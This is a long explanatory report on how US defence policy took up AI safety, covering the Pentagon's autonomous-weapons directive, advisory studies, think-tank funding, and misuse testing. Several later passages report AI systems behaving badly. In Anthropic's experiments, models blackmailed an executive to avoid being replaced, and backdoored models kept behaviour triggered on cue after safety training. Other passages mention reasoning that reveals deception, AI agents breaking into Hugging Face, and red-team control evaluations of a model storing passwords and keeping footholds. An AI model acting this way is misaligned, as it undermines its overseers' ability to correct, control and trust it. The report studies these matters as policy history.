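In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Scharre led the group that drafted it. The directive's stated aim was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit, such as the shootdowns of 2003.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it after one particular tank formation, but autonomous if she sends it to search for any tank of a certain model, because a type of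 target doesn't count as a specific group.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Because it leaves "appropriate" undefined, the Pentagon can treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone that targets people, but outsiders will find it hard to say that a weapon has broken the rule.

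Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request the operator's input. The reviewers also check the plans for testing and require a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon meets these requirements under realistic conditions, with an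 enemy trying to interfere. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch its functions off, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The exemptions from senior review are wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. Aegis and the Patriot are probably exempt in their usual roles, although their accidents did the most to show why people would want a review. Exempt weapons still have to go through ordinary testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers.

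In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials disclosed less about reviews after the directive was revised. Perhaps the Pentagon had built nothing risky enough to need review by 2019, or perhaps programme managers had kept their designs inside the exemptions to avoid the paperwork. In the second case the directive would have worked as a deterrent, though nobody outside the Pentagon could have seen that.

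The 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It added the Pentagon's principles for AI, set up a working group to support the reviewers and extended the exemptions to the defence of unmanned vehicles. It kept the 2012 requirement that testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The definition of failure lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and human error. It does not list systems that have learned the wrong objective, but its general wording about systems that do not perform as intended would cover them. Minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level, and the directive expressly rejects the safest possible course, which would be never to fire.

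It also leaves out much of modern military AI. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It does not require senior review of the targeting aid either, because an officer decides whether to fire, even if he approves each of its marks within seconds.

### The call for a rewrite in 2026

On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, whether the rules were keeping up. The department wanted to increase its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and Ernst said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed for. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating",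 citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran.

His examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within about 90 seconds of launch. He said the policy should reflect the different risks of different uses and change more often. Ernst worried that the technology had advanced faster than the safeguards, while Michael seemed at least as concerned that the safeguards did not fit weapons the Pentagon wanted. They can both favour an update but disagree about whether it should be stricter.

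Two weeks later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. No new version seems to have been published, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is closer to what researchers mean by alignment than the definition in CDAO's lexicon is.

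Outside the Pentagon, people disagreed about what the revision should fix. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing framework. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The definition would then cover programs like the targeting aid. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that machine learning, used in many more settings than older, more limited weapons were, has replaced autonomy itself as the urgent problem. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop foreign adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

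### What the advisers wrote in 2016 and 2017

Between the directive's two versions, advances in machine learning led the Pentagon and its advisers to re-examine autonomy. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) makes the most direct use of the old accidents. He asked how much damage a weapon could do after it fails and before a person regains control. A soldier who mistakes a water tanker for a launcher destroys one tanker, but an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake may repeat it until it runs out of ammunition. Every other weapon with the same software may do likewise.

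Scharre drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. Testing makes such accidents rarer but cannot cover every combination of circumstances, and in war an enemy is looking for the combinations the testers missed. Scharre therefore preferred to combine automation with human control where there is time for it. His argument does not depend on AGI, or even on especially capable machines. One could object that he gives more weight to the errors people prevent than to those they make, as on the Vincennes, but a person's error at least doesn't spread by itself to every other unit.

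The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy*, from the same year, put more emphasis on speed. It concluded that autonomy would be valuable across many missions and that the department had to move faster to benefit. It treated safety largely as a problem of trust. Commanders would not use a system that they couldn't observe, predict, direct or audit, and they might trust it too much if they didn't understand its limits. The board wanted new ways of testing software that keeps learning after delivery, since a test result may be out of date by the time the system reaches a unit. The study made no recommendations about AGI.

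JASON, a group of independent scientists, many of them academic physicists, has advised the US government on defence since 1960. Its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, addressed the fears of an existential threat from AI that Hawking and Musk had helped to spread. It stated that most computer scientists considered these fears at best uninformed. JASON attributed them to predictions about AGI, which it described as a small area of research that got far more attention than its results deserved. It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI.

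JASON's claim about most computer scientists was too strong even then. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance, and nearly half wanted the field to give safety higher priority. Those researchers may not have been typical, but it is hard to call people who had just published at the leading conferences "uninformed". JASON's view of the state of the technology was better supported, since the systems of 2016 were all narrow. It didn't foresee how general language models would become within a few years, but hardly anyone else did.

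JASON was much more worried about existing neural networks. It doubted that engineers could verify and validate them with their usual methods, and thought this might be an obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems, where somebody has to be accountable. The report dismissed the researchers' most extreme fear but took seriously the technical problem that much of their case depends on, which is that nobody can tell what a network has learned by inspecting it.

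*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) went furthest towards making safety a programme of its own. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it at Harvard's Belfer Center for the research agency of the US intelligence community. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, and thought it could change national security as much as any of them. The government had usually been slow to control the dangers of those technologies, so Allen and Chan wanted it to plan for catastrophic risks from AI while pursuing its lead. They recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organisations dedicated to AI safety, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, fund work on fail-safe systems. Most of their argument concerned progress in narrower systems, so a reader who agreed with JASON about AGI could still accept it.

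### Project Maven and the ethical principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get machine learning into use quickly. Its first task was to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After Google's employees learned of the contract in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it withdrew in 2025.

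The protesters objected mainly to helping the armed forces select targets at all, and many would presumably have objected more to a system that worked well. In AI safety terms, they were worried about what the system's owners intended, not whether the system would reliably do it.

The Pentagon saw the protest as a warning that it might lose access to the engineers it needed. Within weeks the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, began work on ethical principles for military AI. In its first AI strategy, released in February 2019, the Pentagon promised leadership in "military ethics and AI safety". The board held public meetings at universities and consulted critics of military AI before approving its principles in October 2019. The secretary of defense adopted a version of them on 21 February 2020.

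Under the five ethical principles that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons repeats them in full. People remain responsible for what AI does. They should minimise unintended bias, understand how the technology works, and test it for well-defined uses throughout its life. They must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

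The department softened some of the wording. The board had proposed that systems should be able to avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and that people or automatic mechanisms should be able to shut down those showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted text replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences" and dropped the reference to escalation. The department may have been only tidying the text, since "consequences" is the broader word, but the change removed the only explicit mention of an AI system making a conflict worse.

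The protest probably affected the timing of the principles and how publicly the board worked on them more than what they required. The protesters wanted a kind of weapon or a project ruled out, and none of the five principles does that. The demands for testing, clear uses and a way to switch systems off resemble the 2012 directive and ordinary safety engineering. The Pentagon already had rules on autonomy and the laws of war, so the principles might well have come without the protest, but the board would have had less reason to seek out its critics. The department later turned the principles into a list of tasks in its 2022 responsible AI plan.

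### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Schmidt was its chairman, and its vice chairman was Robert Work, who had launched Project Maven as deputy secretary of defense. The commission's final report of March 2021, over 700 pages long, begins with the claim that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Most of its recommendations are about catching up or staying ahead.

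The commission's report still gives safety substantial attention. The commission wanted people who depend on AI systems to have "justified confidence" in them, meaning enough evidence that the systems will work. It called for more research on robustness, better testing and more attention to how people work with machines. It also warned that automated forces could escalate a crisis faster than leaders could respond. It therefore recommended that the United States state clearly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China.

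The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if properly tested and lawfully used, and that a ban would be hard to verify and easy for others to break. AGI is marginal in the report. The commission considered its arrival uncertain and based its main recommendations on narrower systems.

### How much came from AI safety research

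The defence texts relied more on accident investigations, human psychology and software engineering than on AI safety research, partly because of when they were written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others turned the field's worries into a list of research problems, appeared only in June 2016. By then, Scharre had published and the Defense Science Board was finishing its study.

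"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and others, also described its subject as "accidents", and some of the problems it covered would have been familiar to readers of reports on Dhahran. One was how to make a system behave sensibly when conditions differ from those of its training. The advisers took up this research, along with the finding that small changes to a picture can fool a neural network, because it fitted their existing concern with reliability and enemy interference. Allen and Chan said the government should build up a field they called "AI safety", and the Defense Innovation Board proposed a yearly conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

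The Pentagon's advisers took much less from the research on misalignment. Amodei's list also includes reward hacking, as with the robotic arm that only seemed to grasp objects, but the Pentagon's principles have no real counterpart to this. The "governable" principle resembles the researchers' concern with keeping control, but it need not have come from their work, since an engineer would want an off switch on any dangerous machine. The advisers seem to have assumed that a system would not resist being switched off, and that a weapon which passed a realistic test would behave the same way in the field. In 2021 there was little experimental evidence against either assumption. By then, researchers who doubted them, some at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, were starting to write directly for defence readers.

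## The think tanks, funders and advisers who brought the concern to defence policy

CSET, where some of those researchers worked, began at Georgetown University in Washington with a grant from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, which recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has also supported several of the other organisations that explained AI safety to defence officials.

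Many people in these organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and has long considered advanced AI to be among the gravest dangers. Critics call the organisations a lobby, while supporters say they provide technical advice that was overdue.

### Building a research centre

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. The foundation expected AI to be good for society overall, but worried about accidents, arms races, and a country striking first for fear of losing its weapons. It thought national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents and may make them more likely. This idea came from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote for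 CNAS. Open Philanthropy had also paid for outreach about that report.

The foundation chose people whom defence officials would listen to. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI. The founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber planner and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. From the start, one of the centre's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

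Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the grant might be premature, because so little was known about advanced AI, and that CSET might attract regulation too early. The foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August the foundation recommended its second-largest grant to CSET.

The table shows the main grants on record. Some figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) gives the RAND figure, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives the second Horizon figure.

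| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over five years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38.9 million over three years |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Technology policy fellowship, later Horizon | $2.9 million |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET's cybersecurity and AI project | $3 million over three years |
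| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $16 million |
| 2023 | Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and Tuna | Horizon | $11.8 million |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total about $102 million. According to a notice on CSET's website, the last was $42 million and would keep the centre running through 2025. That works out at roughly $15 million a year.

### From the centre into government

At the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny left in June 2022 and became head of RAND, a think tank that has advised the US armed forces since the 1940s. Most of President Biden's senior AI officials have since moved to universities and think tanks, and some have joined AI companies, according to Pirate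 Wires' *Biden’s AI policy team*.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service supplies staff at a more junior level. It trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Hosts include the Defense Department and RAND, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director of programmes both came from CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

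All the fellows who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment written for donors. Supporters can take this as proof that the training works, while to critics it means that a short fellowship can lead to a lasting presence in government.

CNAS is older than this network and covers defence as a whole, but it has received money from the same foundation. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, approached security officials more directly in 2026 by setting up a Frontier Security Institute.

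Eric Schmidt paid for a partly separate network. After the National Security Commission on AI closed in 2021, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work, mostly on keeping America ahead of China. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, also indirectly paid the salaries of officials in the White House science office. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) criticised these payments because Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Schmidt and Matheny served on the commission together and later wrote a report with two others for the Hoover Institution on defending against hostile uses of AI. A Pentagon official could therefore hear about AI risk from two sets of donors who disagreed about how much it mattered compared with staying ahead of China.

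Political scientists call a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and policy aims an "epistemic community". Peter Haas, who popularised the term in 1992, argued that officials turn to such networks when they are unsure about the nature of a problem. In 2024 *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, applied the idea to AI safety. It describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, while its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. It also argues that the community's moral convictions are hard to separate from its factual claims. Few military officers read those forums, so someone had to explain the ideas in terms that made sense at the Pentagon.

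### CSET turns misalignment into accidents

The first of three influential attempts was *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a short CSET brief. Its framework comes from safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs cause a system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it is running. The word "assurance" could confuse Pentagon testers, who use it to mean the testing itself.

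Arnold and Toner explain the framework through invented accidents, two of them military. In one, a new American missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner note that a Soviet false alarm and the Vincennes shootdown inspired this scenario. In the other, insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting aid and paint school buses with patterns that the software classifies as hostile. Analysts trust the software and order strikes that kill 140 children.

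Both of these are robustness failures. The specification failures, the closest to misalignment, happen at a power company, on the roads around Los Angeles and in a chip factory. The factory's software, set to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, overheats machines worth over $100 million each, so that nothing is left to package. An officer who read only the military examples would learn that AI can break down or be fooled by an enemy, which armed forces already knew about other equipment, but not that AI might competently pursue the wrong goal.

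The brief treats loss of control even more cautiously. It states in one sentence that an AI system might actively resist control, possibly as a strategy learned in training. Its example is an autopilot that weakens its pilots' commands because engineers designed it to smooth out sudden movements. The autopilot did not learn this behaviour in training, so the example illustrates bad design rather than the researchers' more unusual claim.

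An advantage of this caution was that readers could accept that hurried deployment, fast systems and identical software in many places make accidents worse without believing in AGI. The recommendations were also modest, and none was aimed at the Pentagon in particular. Arnold and Toner wanted organisations to share reports of accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and the government to fund safety research and a national platform for testing AI. They also suggested working with allies, and perhaps China, to prevent accidents.

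### Gladstone turns it into a weapon of mass destruction

In autumn 2022 the State Department commissioned a much more dramatic report from Gladstone AI. The firm had four people and had been founded the year before, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Work began a month before ChatGPT's release, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The firm's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, after talking to more than 200 people in governments, AI laboratories and safety organisations.

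*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes two dangers, the weaponisation of AI and loss of control. It defines loss of control in the language of alignment research, as a future system becoming so capable that it escapes all efforts to contain it. Almost all the language around that definition comes from nuclear and military planning. The paper calls the risks "weapons of mass destruction-like", describes the technology as proliferating, and says the government needs "indications and warnings" of an incident, the intelligence agencies' term for signs of an attack. It groups its recommendations into five "lines of effort", a term used in military campaign plans.

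The most ambitious of the borrowed concepts is the "AI breakout timeline". In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues use it to mean how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a system that matches the most advanced ones. In their example, regulators would keep the breakout time for a system like GPT-4 at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions.

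The measure gives contingency planners a usable number, but the comparison with uranium fails because somebody who steals a trained model can copy it and skip the 18 months. Harris and colleagues worry about this kind of theft, but their proposed limit would protect only against people who build their own systems. It also does little to address loss of control, since a laboratory could lose control of a model that nobody else can build.

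Their executive summary supports its claims largely with statements from AI companies and their leaders, and with a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power. This would hardly have convinced an official who already distrusted the companies. The proposals were far more demanding than CSET's. They included a federal agency with the power to license AI development, criminal liability, and an international agency to check that countries kept to the safeguards.

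The State Department's name made the report sound more official than it was, since its cover says that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the government. Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024) nonetheless presented it to federal technology staff as a warning about human extinction. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the post *AI Safety Action Plan* welcomed the report as detailed and concrete, although its author had only skimmed the full text. The response suggests that Gladstone had kept enough of the original concern for safety researchers to recognise it. Congress has not created the licensing agency that the report proposed.

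### CNAS turns it into an insider threat

By March 2026 CNAS could write about misalignment by name for defence readers, as it did in *Off Target*. The paper had three young authors. One had worked on a textbook at the Center for AI Safety, and another had spent time at the Defense Department. Paul Scharre and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven, commented on drafts. Coefficient Giving paid for the paper, and CNAS states that its donors have no control over what it publishes.

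The paper begins with the Patriot accidents, then explains why making systems more reliable would not fix misalignment. Much of the rest describes alignment research in terms from counterintelligence and cyber defence. An AI system that helps build its successors has "trusted insider access". One that seeks power might store passwords or keep a foothold on outside computers, as a hacker would.

The main practical proposal is therefore that, before using a powerful model for sensitive work, an agency should ask a team to play the part of a model working against its operators. The team would get the access the model would have, perhaps to email and code, and try to cause harm without being caught. Safety researchers call this a control evaluation. A security officer would recognise it as similar to testing whether a building is safe from a disloyal employee, and could run it without deciding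 how likely the model is to be disloyal.

CNAS could also draw on experiments done after Arnold and Toner wrote. In one, Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. In another, Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. CNAS accepts the criticism that the blackmail scenario was unrealistic, and says that models have misbehaved less severely in real use than in experiments. It still counts failures in contrived tests, because they leave developers less able to give assurances about how models will behave in other situations.

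Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning reveals an intention to deceive. Drawing on some of this research, CNAS advises agencies not to reject a model for this reason, because that would reward developers for training models to hide their reasoning and make deception harder to find. It also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

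CNAS presents alignment as a condition for adopting AI more widely. It expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, and says the advantage will go to whoever has systems they can rely on. This argument probably appeals to readers who want AI quickly. But if alignment matters because it helps America win, an official who thinks delay is the greater danger has little reason to wait for it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy had already reached that conclusion.

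### The charge of undue influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the report. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant dangers instead of rules that would restrain AI companies immediately.

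That December Politico covered RAND, which had helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Matheny the following September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Cruz also pointed out that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. The letter is partisan and was written weeks before an election, and in much of it Cruz accuses the Biden administration of censorship.

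The suspicion of self-interest has some basis. Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI early on, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows working on policies in which their funders have an interest, even if nobody tells them what to do.

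Self-interest cannot explain everything, though. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic existed, and warned on its grant page that heavy regulation might do harm. The influence was also less hidden than Lazzaro's word "covertly" suggests, since the foundation describes its grants and its reasons for them on its website.

Those named mainly argued in their defence that the fellows and officials worked for the government, not the donors. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices direct the fellows' work. Some of its fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic claims about AI. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations on some of the executive order's provisions. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden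 and the senior White House staff".

The documents on Buchanan's appointment support him on one point. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which permits this arrangement, also lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries themselves, and Trump's administration has used it to hire AI experts too. Horizon's defence does not settle the larger question of its influence, because a programme can attract people who worry about AI without screening for them, and the choice of AI as a subject already affects what a senator's office spends its time on.

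Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, compared with CSET's roughly $15 million a year. Research and lobbying are different activities, but the comparison suggests that safety donors faced competition.

Later versions of the charge cited much larger sums. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story that said a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, and calls the story deceptive. By the story's own figures, only about a tenth of that sum went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

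### Did the channel change policy?

The strongest evidence of influence concerns the 2023 executive order. Matheny told RAND staff that October that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. But the White House had already decided to issue an order, and it may have chosen advisers who agreed with it. Cruz's six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem, because RAND's official testified on 19 September, only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the draft, he may have been recommending measures that were in it. Earlier drafts, with a record of who proposed each change, would show which measures came from RAND.

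The network lost access in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and brought in advisers who had criticised it. Yet by May 2026 his team was close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026). People around the president had evidently found their own reasons to support such policies, perhaps because of what the new models could do. Two weeks later Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had helped persuade him not to sign the order. So support for safety measures could return without the network's people in the White House, but rival donors could still block those measures.

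The fellowships would be easier to study. Senator Jim Banks, who had a Horizon fellow in his office, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Comparing offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want a fellow. A better study, which nobody appears to have done, would compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one.

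The evidence of influence on the Pentagon is weaker. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons predates the whole network, and the 2020 ethical principles took little from AI safety research. "Off Target" appeared three months after Congress passed the defence act for 2026, so it cannot have inspired the act's committee on advanced AI, though earlier work by the same people might have.

The paper could still affect how the department carries out the act. CNAS wants the new standards for assessing AI models to treat alignment separately from reliability, which the Pentagon's older rules do not do. If the standards include that distinction, the network could fairly claim some of the credit. But the Pentagon also quarrelled with Anthropic in early 2026, partly over how to handle unreliable and misaligned models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Pentagon officials could have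 learned to make the distinction from either event.

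## How weapons misuse and rivalry with China turned safety into security

Defence officials could worry about AI without believing it would be misaligned, because somebody might use a model to make a weapon and China might build better models than the United States. These two worries probably did more than any argument about loss of control to bring security agencies into testing frontier AI, and they also narrowed what the agencies test for.

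### How testers measure misuse

Researchers usually test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by comparing two groups. One group does a planning exercise with only the internet, and the other does it with the internet and the model. Experts grade the results, and the difference between the groups' grades is the model's "uplift". In January 2024 RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made by teams with and without a language model. OpenAI tested 100 people at about the same time. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance.

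Both studies used models from 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted such a weapon. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model would help. Written plans are also only a rough guide to the danger, since making a weapon takes laboratory skill.

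Hacking is easier to test, because a model can attempt something close to the real task. Testers hide a piece of text on a practice network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and see whether it finds the text. In late 2024 the British AI Safety Institute found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 36 per cent of tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A year later it found that the leading models completed about 50 per cent, and reported the first model to complete tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Practice networks often have nobody defending them, so these results may overstate what a model could do to a well-guarded target.

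Developers often give government testers models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because a model that refuses to help with a task may still be capable of it. Testers also look for weaknesses in the models and their safeguards. The official documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

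### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave misuse testing a legal basis. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception (Federal Register, 2023). It thus listed the safety researchers' concern, loss of human control, alongside two threats that security agencies already recognised.

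The order made companies tell the government about their training of such models, their protections against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report any tests concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

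The rules at first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in less than twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Computation is only a rough measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds.

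A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the 2023 order, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the risk of models acting on their own. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, would run classified cyber tests. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, would test whether models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

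For biological and chemical weapons, the memorandum called for a plan for classified tests, including precautions so that nobody would mistake them for work on offensive weapons. Agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days. The institute and the Energy Department would each report to the president at least once a year through the national security adviser.

In November 2024 the institute set up TRAINS, a joint taskforce of testers from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and the departments of homeland security and health. This allowed, for example, a biologist who could recognise a dangerous answer to work with someone who knew how to get a model to produce one.

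The institute was not responsible for testing AI that the government itself wanted to use for national security. The agency buying the system had to do that. A finding by the institute that a model couldn't help a terrorist would therefore not show whether an artillery officer could use the same model to identify a rocket launcher.

The memorandum's first deadline for new tests was 21 February 2025, 120 days after it was issued and a month after Biden left office.

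### What survived the change of president

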